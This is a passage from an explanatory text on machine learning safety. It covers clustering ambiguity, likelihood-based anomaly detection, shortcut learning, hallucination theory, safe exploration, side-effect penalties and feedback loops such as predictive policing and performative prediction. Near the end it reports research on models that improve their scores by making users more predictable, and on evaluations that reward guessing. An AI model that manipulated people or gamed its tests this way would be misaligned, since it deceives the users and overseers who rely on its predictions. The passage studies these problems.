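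How much the omission matters depends on who can reach the system and what they would gain from attacking it. A hospital that trains on its own archive and takes scans only from its own machines can reasonably worry more about a new scanner than about an attacker. A company that checks identities by camera, or trains an agent on public web text, has to plan for attackers as well as ordinary changes in its data.

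## Unsupervised learning: errors with no label to check against

A hospital that suspects mistakes in its labels can ask a second radiologist to check them. An anomaly detector trained without labels has none to check, and its training loss doesn't show whether it finds tumours, so the hospital needs another way to test it.

### Four sources of error

Smith and colleagues list four sources of error in unsupervised learning, which they take from Liang and Klein's *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning* (2008). All four can affect the hospital's detector:

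- Approximation error comes from a badly specified objective. The detector looks for unusual scans, but the hospital wants scans with signs of disease.
- Identifiability error arises when the choice of parameters makes different inputs hard to tell apart. If the detector describes the archive as two groups of scans, dividing them by scanner may fit as well as dividing them by disease.
- Estimation error comes from too little data. With only three scans of people with one lung, the detector will probably flag the fourth as strange.
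- Optimisation error comes from the algorithm. Training may settle on a poor description of the archive although a better one exists.

The hospital can look for the last two errors without labels. If the archive is too small, the detector will fit new scans much worse than archived ones. Retraining it from other starting values may find a better solution. The hospital can't detect a wrong or ambiguous objective from the likelihood, and collecting more scans fixes neither.

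### Two equally good groupings

Clustering, which sorts data into groups, shows the ambiguity most clearly. Suppose the hospital records two measurements for each scan. Pneumonia makes the lung whiter, and the new scanner gives stronger contrast:

| Scan | Contrast | Whiteness |
|---|---|---|
| A: old scanner, healthy | 0 | 0 |
| B: old scanner, pneumonia | 0 | 1 |
| C: new scanner, healthy | 1 | 0 |
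| D: new scanner, pneumonia | 1 | 1 |

K-means, a standard method, looks for the groups with the smallest total squared distance between each scan and the centre of its group. Grouping by scanner (A with B, C with D) puts every scan 0.5 from its centre, for a total of $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$. Grouping by disease (A with C, B with D) also gives 1, and adding a million more scans in the same proportions would not break the tie.

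Changing the units can make the software group patients by scanner instead of by disease. If someone records contrast on a scale with numbers twice as large, grouping by scanner still scores 1 but grouping by disease scores 4, and the software picks the grouping with the lower score.

### Kleinberg's theorem

One might hope that a better clustering method would avoid such arbitrary choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a limit on that hope. A method in Kleinberg's sense takes the distance between every pair of patients and returns one division into groups. Three conditions seem reasonable:

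- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: every possible division is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if patients in the same group move closer together and patients in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method meets all three. If one did, richness would guarantee that some distances $d_1$ put all the patients in one group and other distances $d_2$ split them in two. Multiplying $d_2$ by a small enough positive number makes every distance smaller than its counterpart in $d_1$, and scale invariance means the result is still two groups. But all the patients are in one group under $d_1$, so going from $d_1$ to the shrunken $d_2$ only moves members of the same group closer together. Consistency then requires one group, which is a contradiction.

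Any two of the conditions are compatible, so a designer can give one up. Most critics would drop consistency. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García (2018), in *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering*, point out that this condition lets distances within a group shrink unevenly. One group can turn into two tight clumps far apart, and a consistent method must still report a single group. Their weaker condition requires one rule for the whole dataset, so that pairs at the same distance shrink or stretch alike. They present a method that meets this condition and the other two. A method can also fix the number of groups in advance, which gives up richness instead.

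The problem also eases when the output is a hierarchy, with small groups nested inside larger ones, because the method can report both the original group and the two clumps. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that infinitely many hierarchical methods meet versions of all three conditions. These methods can disagree about much of the hierarchy, but any finite collection of them agrees on groups that are far enough apart. A hospital that wants to act on a grouping of its patients can therefore put more trust in groups that several methods find.

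Kuroda and colleagues also found a fault in common software that builds a hierarchy by merging two groups at a time. When three patients are equally similar, the program has to merge two of them first. They prove that every method restricted to such merges sometimes depends on how the patients are numbered, so reordering the file may change the result.

### Unfamiliar pictures with higher likelihood

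An anomaly detector based on density assumes that the model gives unfamiliar inputs a lower density than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalising flow. Such a model uses an invertible function $f$ to turn a picture $x$ into a point $z$ that follows a bell curve, which allows an exact calculation of the density:

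$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The researchers trained one model on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles, and another on pictures of clothing. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures from another dataset |
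|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave a higher likelihood to pictures unlike anything they had trained on than to pictures like their training data. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value means the model assigns a typical picture of a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the probability density of a typical picture of an animal or vehicle. Two other types of model did the same. Pictures of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value. A hospital detector with this fault might rate a blank image from a broken machine as more normal than the real scans.

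### Why it happens

Nalisnick and colleagues at first suspected the stretching term, but the effect persisted in a model where that term was the same for every picture. For this kind of model, they traced it to variance. If both datasets have the same average picture, the difference in expected log-likelihood is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big[\,H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\,\big]$$

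Here $p^*$ is the training distribution, $q$ is the other distribution, $\Sigma$ measures how much the pixels vary, and $H$ is the curvature of the model's log-density. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data that vary less get a higher likelihood. House numbers have about the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Making pictures greyer reduces their variance, and this raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

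In many dimensions, a point can have high probability density and still be unusual. For example, if an example consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every value is 0. But the squared values of a typical example add up to about 3,072, and an example close to all zeros almost never occurs, because the region around that point is so small that it holds hardly any of the probability.

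In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) review several other explanations. Simple pictures tend to get high likelihoods, which fits the result for single colours. Flows may learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what a picture shows. The model may also have estimated the density badly.

Some of the trouble would remain even with a perfect model, because density depends on how one records the data. Suppose the widths of the white patches on the archived scans are spread evenly between 1 and 5 cm. All the patches have the same density when measured by width, but a 1 cm patch has five times the density of a 5 cm patch when measured by area, because widening a patch by a given amount adds more area if the patch is already wide. A detector with a density threshold could therefore flag the wide patches if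 the file records area and treat all patches alike if it records width, even though the patients are the same.

### Where the likelihood question stands

The paradox is unresolved for images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats it as a limit on detectors that rely on likelihood. Better models don't necessarily help. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the internal features of an image network, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of unfamiliar pictures steadily improved. A modern diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, also failed badly. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows mostly beat fully trained ones.

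*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes a fix that leaves the model unchanged. The method compares each input with a stored set of familiar examples and distorts inputs more the less they resemble those examples. Heavier distortion lowers the likelihood, so unfamiliar pictures score lower than familiar ones. The order stays correct even when the flow receives only noise in place of the picture, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with stored examples.

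Flows are more promising for tables of patient records than for scans. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. It had the highest average AUC of 14 detectors, at 0.86. They report that the paradox is rare in such data, but their definition is strict. They count a dataset only if enough rival detectors beat the flow and every one that does so leads by more than a set margin, so a single narrow lead rules the dataset out. One dataset didn't count even though the flow did worse than chance on it. The average AUC is stronger evidence for the flow, although the researchers chose each detector's settings using known anomalies, which a hospital may not have.

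### A shortcut learned without labels

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in two uses of unsupervised models. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the people around it.

The first use was diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays early in a pandemic, when few examples exist. The researchers combined 2,597 NIH scans that predate the disease with 535 scans from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of them COVID-positive. PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, turned each scan into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the image. A simple classifier then learned to recognise COVID-19 from these numbers. People wrote the captions, so PubMedCLIP is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody labelled its training images for this task.

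The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans, was 88.6 percent. It classified every NIH scan in the test correctly. On the GitHub scans, its accuracy was 75.2 percent, and it misclassified 40 percent of those without COVID-19 as positive.

To find out why, the researchers examined which scans PubMedCLIP treats as similar. The similarity of two scans $x$ and $x'$ is a sum over the numbers $\Phi_k$ in their representations:

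$$\text{similarity}(x, x') = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Their method, BiLRP, traces each number back through the network to the parts of the scan that produced it and pairs up the parts of the two scans. Suppose two scans both have a 3 for the number that responds to printed text and a 1 for the number that responds to the lungs. Their similarity is $9 + 1 = 10$, and text accounts for 90 percent of it. In PubMedCLIP, pairs of COVID-positive scans were similar largely because both scans had text-like annotations.

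The classifier inherited the fault and treated marks in the upper right corner, typical of NIH scans, as evidence against COVID-19. Healthy patients in the GitHub collection lacked those marks, so it often misclassified their scans as showing COVID-19.

The 40 percent figure is rough because it comes from 10 errors on only 25 negative scans from GitHub. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

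### Defects missed after an improvement

The other use was factory inspection, tested on MVTec-AD, a public set of product photographs in 15 categories. The main detector scores a new picture by its squared distance from the nearest pictures of flawless products. The researchers kept only the five categories where it had worked well, including bottles and pills.

They traced the detector's scores back to pixels and to frequencies, where a high frequency means fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Much of each score came from the actual defect, but part came from fine detail in the background. They then replaced the crude method for shrinking photographs to the detector's input size with one that smooths edges. The pictures got better, but the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

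Background noise had been adding a steady amount to the scores. Suppose the detector flags anything above 10, a defect adds 6 and the noise adds 5, so a defective product scores 11. If smoothing cuts the noise to 2, the same product scores 8 and passes. A new threshold might fix part of the problem, but someone first has to notice that the old one no longer works.

PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a pretrained network, also got worse. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

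### Is the data or the training method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the design of the model and its training. They compared three general image models on photographs of trucks and fish. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, relied on printed logos, and its accuracy on trucks fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent when the researchers pasted a logo onto every picture. The logo barely affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match two altered crops of the same picture. In the fish photographs, all three models focused on the people holding the fish. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so matching people is an easy way to match crops.

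This comparison doesn't fully separate method from data, because CLIP also learned from different pictures. The factory detector provides a cleaner test. The researchers kept the same training pictures and changed only the power $p$ in the distance:

$$\sum_i |x_i - u_i|^p$$

Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 each, and noise changes 50,000 pixels by 0.1 each. The defect contributes 100 whatever the value of $p$, while the noise contributes 5,000 with $p = 1$, 500 with $p = 2$ and 5 with $p = 4$. Accordingly, the F1 score after the change in resizing was 0.74 with $p = 1$, 0.80 with $p = 2$ and 0.83 with $p = 4$. All three had scored above 0.9 before the change.

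In the COVID-19 experiment, the data were more to blame. Every positive scan came from GitHub and every NIH scan was negative, so any mark that identified the source helped the classifier predict the label. The researchers didn't report results for a purely supervised model trained on the same scans, but such a model might have made the same mistake.

### How one flaw spreads

A shortcut in a classifier affects one task. A representation can supply dozens of tools, each with its own small classifier on top:

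$$f(x) = w^{\top}\Phi(x) + \theta$$

Each team chooses its own weights $w$ and constant $\theta$, but all use the same $\Phi(x)$. If the representation gives two scans the same numbers, no choice of $w$ can tell them apart. If it responds strongly to printed text and weakly to the lungs, training tends to make every team's tool rely on the text wherever text predicts the label. Each tool can still pass its own tests, because the test scans carry the same kind of text.

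The tools can then fail together, for example when a new style of annotation appears. Suppose the hospital uses one tool to find pneumonia and another to double-check, and each misses 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss about 1 case in 100. But if the errors come from the shared representation, both may miss the same 10 in 100, in which case the second tool catches none of the cases the first missed.

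Fixing the fault in each tool means repeating the work for every new task, so Kauffmann and colleagues recommend correcting the representation itself. Whoever maintains the pretrained model has to make that correction. Kauffmann and colleagues note that a known flaw can persist because retraining is expensive and new releases are infrequent.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and no label marks a sentence as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, for statistical reasons, this training leads a model to produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

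Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ a set of plausible false ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training text and half are random picks from $E$. The model can serve as a judge that accepts a statement if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. Call its error rate on the quiz $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ and the share of false statements the model writes $\text{err}_{\text{gen}}$. Then:

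$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes them at least a share $a$ of the time.
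2. Suppose the judge rejects a share $b$ of the training text. The model then gives at least $b - \delta$ of its probability to statements below the threshold. At most $|V|$ of those are valid, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so false ones get at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$.
3. Each kind of item makes up half the quiz, so $a + b = 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right date for 60 percent of people and guesses evenly among all 365 dates for the rest. When it judges whether dates are correct, it rejects the true dates for the other 40 percent and accepts no false ones, so its error on the quiz is 20 percent. Here $\delta$ is zero, and by the inequality at least 39.7 percent of the model's answers are false. The actual share is 39.9 percent.

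Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many arbitrary facts like these a model will get wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. The estimate is based on an old statistical result that the share of items seen once approximates the chance that the next item is new. Facts with a pattern, such as spelling, are easier to judge, which is consistent with the fact that language models rarely misspell words.

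### Objections to the statistical account

A program that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The inequality still holds for this program, but the training text rarely contains that reply, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is too weak to imply any errors. The bound is therefore informative for models that closely imitate their training text. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and say that false statements are not inevitable. They expect $\delta$ to be small after ordinary pretraining, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities could lower its loss.

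The theory also treats every statement as either valid or false, but much writing has no clear standard of truth, and a biography with one wrong date counts as a failure just like a wholly invented one. The theory's assumption that all training text is true is less of a problem for the argument, because real text contains falsehoods that a model may repeat.

The paper's evidence is limited. A leading open model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. That illustrates the claim but doesn't measure it. The paper also cites results for GPT-4, whose confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after later training stages. Those results come from multiple-choice questions and measure $\delta$ only indirectly. A direct test would compare a model's errors on many facts with how often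 each fact appears in its training text, which requires access to that text.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence a model should exceed before answering. With $t = 0.9$, the deduction is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure.

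### Checks that work without training labels

A detector trained without labels can still be tested with them. The hospital could collect 50 scans with confirmed tumours and run them through the detector after every change of equipment. At the factory detector's miss rates, it would miss about 2 of the 50 before the change in resizing and about 13 after it, an increase that is hard to overlook. The test covers only the kinds of tumour in the collection. The COVID-19 result also shows that the hospital should report the detector's performance on each source of scans separately, which requires knowing where each scan came from.

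People can use explanation tools without knowing where the scans came from or choosing a particular task. One such tool, BiLRP, revealed the reliance on text without anyone having to suspect it first. But a person still has to look at the results and recognise that a clue is irrelevant, and nobody can do this for every output. Irrelevant clues are easy to recognise when they are printed words, but harder when they are patterns of fine noise.

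Combining several models helps if they have different faults. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five flows of the same design, and the average still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the training pictures. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) reports that combining detectors of three designs improved on the individual ones. One detector measured distance from the training pictures, one tried to reconstruct each picture, and one used features from a trained network. On photographs of zips, the network-feature detector had an AUC of 0.92 and the reconstruction detector 0.35, but on metal grids the reconstruction detector did better, with 0.75 against 0.52.

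Removing the misleading feature gave the largest measured gains in the 2024 experiments. With the changed resizing, blurring the input to remove fine detail raised the factory detector's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93. In CLIP, removing the internal features that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with a pasted logo from 80.5 to 85.0 percent, with no loss on the original pictures. The researchers chose and tested each repair for a fault they already knew about, so the results don't show how well it would work against an unknown shortcut. They also didn't report this repair for the COVID-19 classifier. A blur could hide hairline cracks, and a model without text features would be a poor basis for a tool that has to read labels on medicine bottles.

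## When outputs change later inputs: exploration and feedback loops

The hospital can test its anomaly detector on a stored set of scans because the detector's outputs don't change the scans. This reasoning fails when a model's outputs affect the data it later receives, as they do by design in RL. Retraining a supervised model on data that its outputs have influenced can create the same feedback loop, often without anyone noticing.

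### Learning by trying

An RL system has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. The simplest method is to act at random some of the time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tiny test worlds, one of which shows the danger. A robot that can't survive water has to cross an island to reach a goal. Suppose it has learned the best route, which runs beside the water for 20 steps, but still moves at random on 10 percent of its steps. If one of the four directions leads into the water, the robot has a 2.5 percent chance of falling in at each step and about a 40 percent chance over the whole route.

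A mistake during learning can destroy a real robot or hurt a real patient, whereas a robot in a video game can start again. Leike and colleagues therefore require the robot to stay out of the water both during and after learning, and they tell it how far away the water is. Neither of the two standard RL programs they tried solved their test worlds satisfactorily. One of them, Rainbow, chose every action at random at the start of training, so it had no way to avoid the water then.

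### Putting a limit on harm

A designer can deduct points for harm, but must then guess how many. A constrained decision process replaces the guess with a limit. The system still looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$, but it also records a cost $c_t$ at each step and has to keep the expected total below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

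Suppose the hospital will accept an average of at most 0.3 CTs per patient from its scan-ordering policy. If it deducts a fixed 2 points for each CT, the policy orders one whenever the expected gain is more than 2 points, so the average number of CTs depends on the patients. If the hospital sets the limit of 0.3 instead, a common training method raises the deduction while the average is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below.

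The limit applies to an average, so three CTs for every tenth patient and none for the others would satisfy it. It also applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, and earlier versions may exceed it while they learn. The limit does not restrict harms that nobody counted.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, tested the simpler approach of fixed deductions on a simulated delivery vehicle. It lost 10 points for hitting an obstacle and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. A separate team then checked the trained vehicle from random starting positions and from positions close to the obstacle:

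| | Required | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. It fell six missions short out of 250, which chance could explain. The time in unsafe zones is a bigger concern, partly because the original requirement was never to spend more than 20 steps there, and an average of 15.5 could include many missions that went over. The test didn't include a constrained version of the vehicle, so it doesn't show whether a limit would have worked better than deductions.

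### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a separate program that checks whether each action is safe before the system carries it out, and replaces any action that fails the check. Unlike a limit on average cost, a shield can protect people during learning. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that learns to fly by RL. Whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine takes over and makes it climb.

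Like a fallback controller, the shield has to act while harm can still be avoided. Let $K$ be the set of situations from which a trusted backup policy can avoid harm. The shield allows an action only if the situation that follows is also in $K$. The lorry that needed 62.5 metres to stop must therefore keep at least that distance clear ahead. On a wet road that halves its braking power, it needs 125 metres. A shield set for a dry road would let it drive to a point where no action can prevent a crash.

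Amodei and colleagues consider fixed rules adequate when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A system that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for fixed rules to cover. Asking a person to approve risky actions helps only if the system can tell which actions are risky and can wait for an answer. Imrie and colleagues suggest a shield as a possible repair if their vehicle fails after deployment, but they didn't test one.

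### Practising in a simulator

Most robot developers train their systems in a simulator first, because a crash there hurts nobody. Amodei and colleagues propose that a system learn in simulation what is dangerous and then explore more cautiously in the real world. The simulator supplies the training data, and Imrie and colleagues argue that developers should check it as they would a dataset. Its physics must match reality, and it must cover the situations the system will meet.

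Their vehicle shows that simulated training can cover some situations poorly even when the physics is exact. The simulator placed every object at random, so the vehicle probably had little practice at starting beside the obstacle, where it did worst. When the physics is imperfect, the robot may also behave differently from its simulated copy. Developers may then have to continue training on the real machine, where exploration is dangerous again.

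### Side effects and penalties for impact

A system can also do damage after it has finished learning, because its reward covers only the task. Leike and colleagues built a world in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a longer route leaves it where the agent can move it back. The visible reward counts only the goal and the number of steps, so it favours the short route.

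Nobody can list every object that a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for changing the world. The obvious versions misfire:

- Penalising any difference from the starting state gives a cleaning robot a reason to stop people from moving the chairs, since it loses points for changes it didn't make.
- Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem. But a robot that earns a reward for switching off a forgotten stove may then switch it back on, because the stove would have been on without it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for instance while carrying a heavy box.
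- Penalising the robot's power to influence its surroundings can lead it to smash a vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later. One common measure of influence also rates a button that cuts off a million homes as trivial, because it offers only two choices.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalise changes in what the agent could still achieve. The designer gives the agent one or more extra goals $R_i$, which can be arbitrary, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action $a$ in situation $s$:

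$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn on extra goal $i$ after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the extra goal is to bring the box to the left wall, which is worth 10 points. If the agent pushes the box into the wrong corner, it can never earn those points, so the penalty is $10\lambda$. If it pushes the box somewhere it can still earn 9, the penalty is $\lambda$.

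The researchers tested this in SafeLife, a game in which cell patterns grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for a task and nothing for sparing the green patterns along the way. Its single extra goal came from a network that had learned to summarise the screen as one number. They compared it with the same RL method without a penalty, and with a naive penalty for any change from the starting state:

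| Task | Side effects (no penalty = 100%) | Reward compared with no penalty | Naive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Equal | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

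The naive penalty works well when nothing else in the world moves. In the last task, where cells change by themselves, the agent wandered and achieved nothing. Turner and colleagues' penalty worked in all four tasks, but in one it prevented only a quarter of the damage. The agents mostly played the levels they had trained on, and damage tended to rise when training covered more levels. With a very strong penalty, the agent stopped moving. The method also leaves exploration as dangerous as before, because it shapes only what the agent eventually learns.

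### Patrols that create their own records

Supervised learning has no exploration step, so a model can keep making the same wrong predictions because the data that would correct them is never collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software used to decide where police patrol. Its example is PredPol, which the Los Angeles police and other US forces were using at the time. PredPol predicts crime from past records, and officers add to those records mainly in the places it sends them.

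Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits an area with a probability equal to its share of past records, and adds a record if a crime turns up. Let $x$ be A's share of the records, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding a crime on a visit. A's expected share of new records is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

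The records can settle only where this equals $x$, which happens only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ if the two crime rates differ. With crime rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the model ends up sending every patrol to B, although B should get just over half of them.

With rates this close, the drift is extremely slow. A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so if the two areas start with equal records, B's would have to grow by a factor of 100 billion before A had a tenth as many. In practice, chance in the early records matters more. If both areas have the same crime rate and start with one record each, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and collecting more data never corrects the imbalance.

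Patrols concentrate in one area much faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past records and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first area should receive 56.7 percent of patrols. When the simulation discarded 1 percent of records a day, that area's share rose to 100 percent within 1,000 days.

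Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is present. Giving those reports half the weight removes most of the error in the simple model, and its formula then assigns the first area about 60 percent of patrols. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

The researchers' remedy is to discard some of the records. If officers go to A on 90 percent of days, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes they find there and 10 percent of those they find in B. With equal crime rates $\lambda$, A then contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda$ records a day and B contributes the same number, $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda$. In the Oakland simulation, this filter brought patrols close to the correct shares. When the researchers simulated PredPol itself for a year, its predictions varied widely from run to run without the filter. With the filter, they stayed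 near the right ratio but were still noisy.

The filter corrects for where officers go, but not for what they choose to record or whom residents choose to report. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed, and that their solution might fail if they are. Sending officers to areas at random would also break the loop, but it would put some patrols in places where the software predicts little crime. Random patrols are a form of exploration, which the hospital needs too. If radiologists read only the scans that its classifier flags, the cases the classifier misses are never recorded as errors in the archive, so retraining can't correct them.

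### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such loops in general. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. Its performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

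$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Developers who notice that the data have changed usually retrain, which means finding the best model for the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

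$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.

Suppose a bank predicts what percentage of its borrowers will default and charges more interest when it expects more defaults. Without any extra interest, 4 percent would default, and each percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to the actual rate. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, which holds here because $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the bank first predicts 4 percent, 6 percent default. It retrains and predicts 6 percent, and the actual rate rises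 to 7. With further retraining, the rate rises to 7.5 and approaches 8. If each point in the prediction added 1.2 points instead, the predictions would go from 4 to 8.8 to 14.6 and keep climbing.

Some loops have no stable model. If a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers take it and jam it, and if the app predicts a jam, they stay away and the road is clear. An app that retrains each day on the previous day's traffic is therefore wrong every day. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives another case with no stable model. Even where a stable model exists, the theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally lack, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. However, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining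 can converge without a bowl-shaped loss under a somewhat different assumption about how the data respond.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

At 8 percent, the bank's prediction is exactly right, so nobody has a reason to retrain the model. But the bank has doubled the number of defaults, and its loss function has no term for the defaults it causes.

A stable model can even be the worst possible one by its own measure. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a short example. Let the model be a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, let the data always equal $z = 0.7\theta$, and let the loss be $-\theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. For fixed data, the best model is $\theta = z$, so each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.7 and it shrinks towards 0. But the loss that a model really incurs is

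$$PR(\theta) = -0.7\,\theta^2 + 0.5\,\theta^2 = -0.2\,\theta^2$$

This is highest at 0. Retraining meets Perdomo and colleagues' condition and steadily converges to the worst model, because each round treats the data as fixed.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to the model and then minimising the performative risk directly. This requires deploying different models and watching how people respond, so the developer of a supervised model also has to experiment on people. Lower performative risk isn't always desirable. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, people's outcomes drift towards whatever the model predicts. With moderate settings, the stable model correctly predicts a 75 percent chance of some outcome for one group. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83 percent when the true figure is 77. The exaggerated prediction lowers the risk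 because it pushes people towards more predictable outcomes.

### Predictors that change their users

A news site may score its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The score can improve because the recommender learns what readers like or because readers become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates which training methods lead a model to improve its score in the second way.

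In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so it should answer 0 for both. But if it gives a less accurate answer for one of them, anything above 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Models trained with ordinary supervised learning almost never learned to do this, because the training adjusts the model by the error on the current prediction and gives no credit for making later predictions easier.

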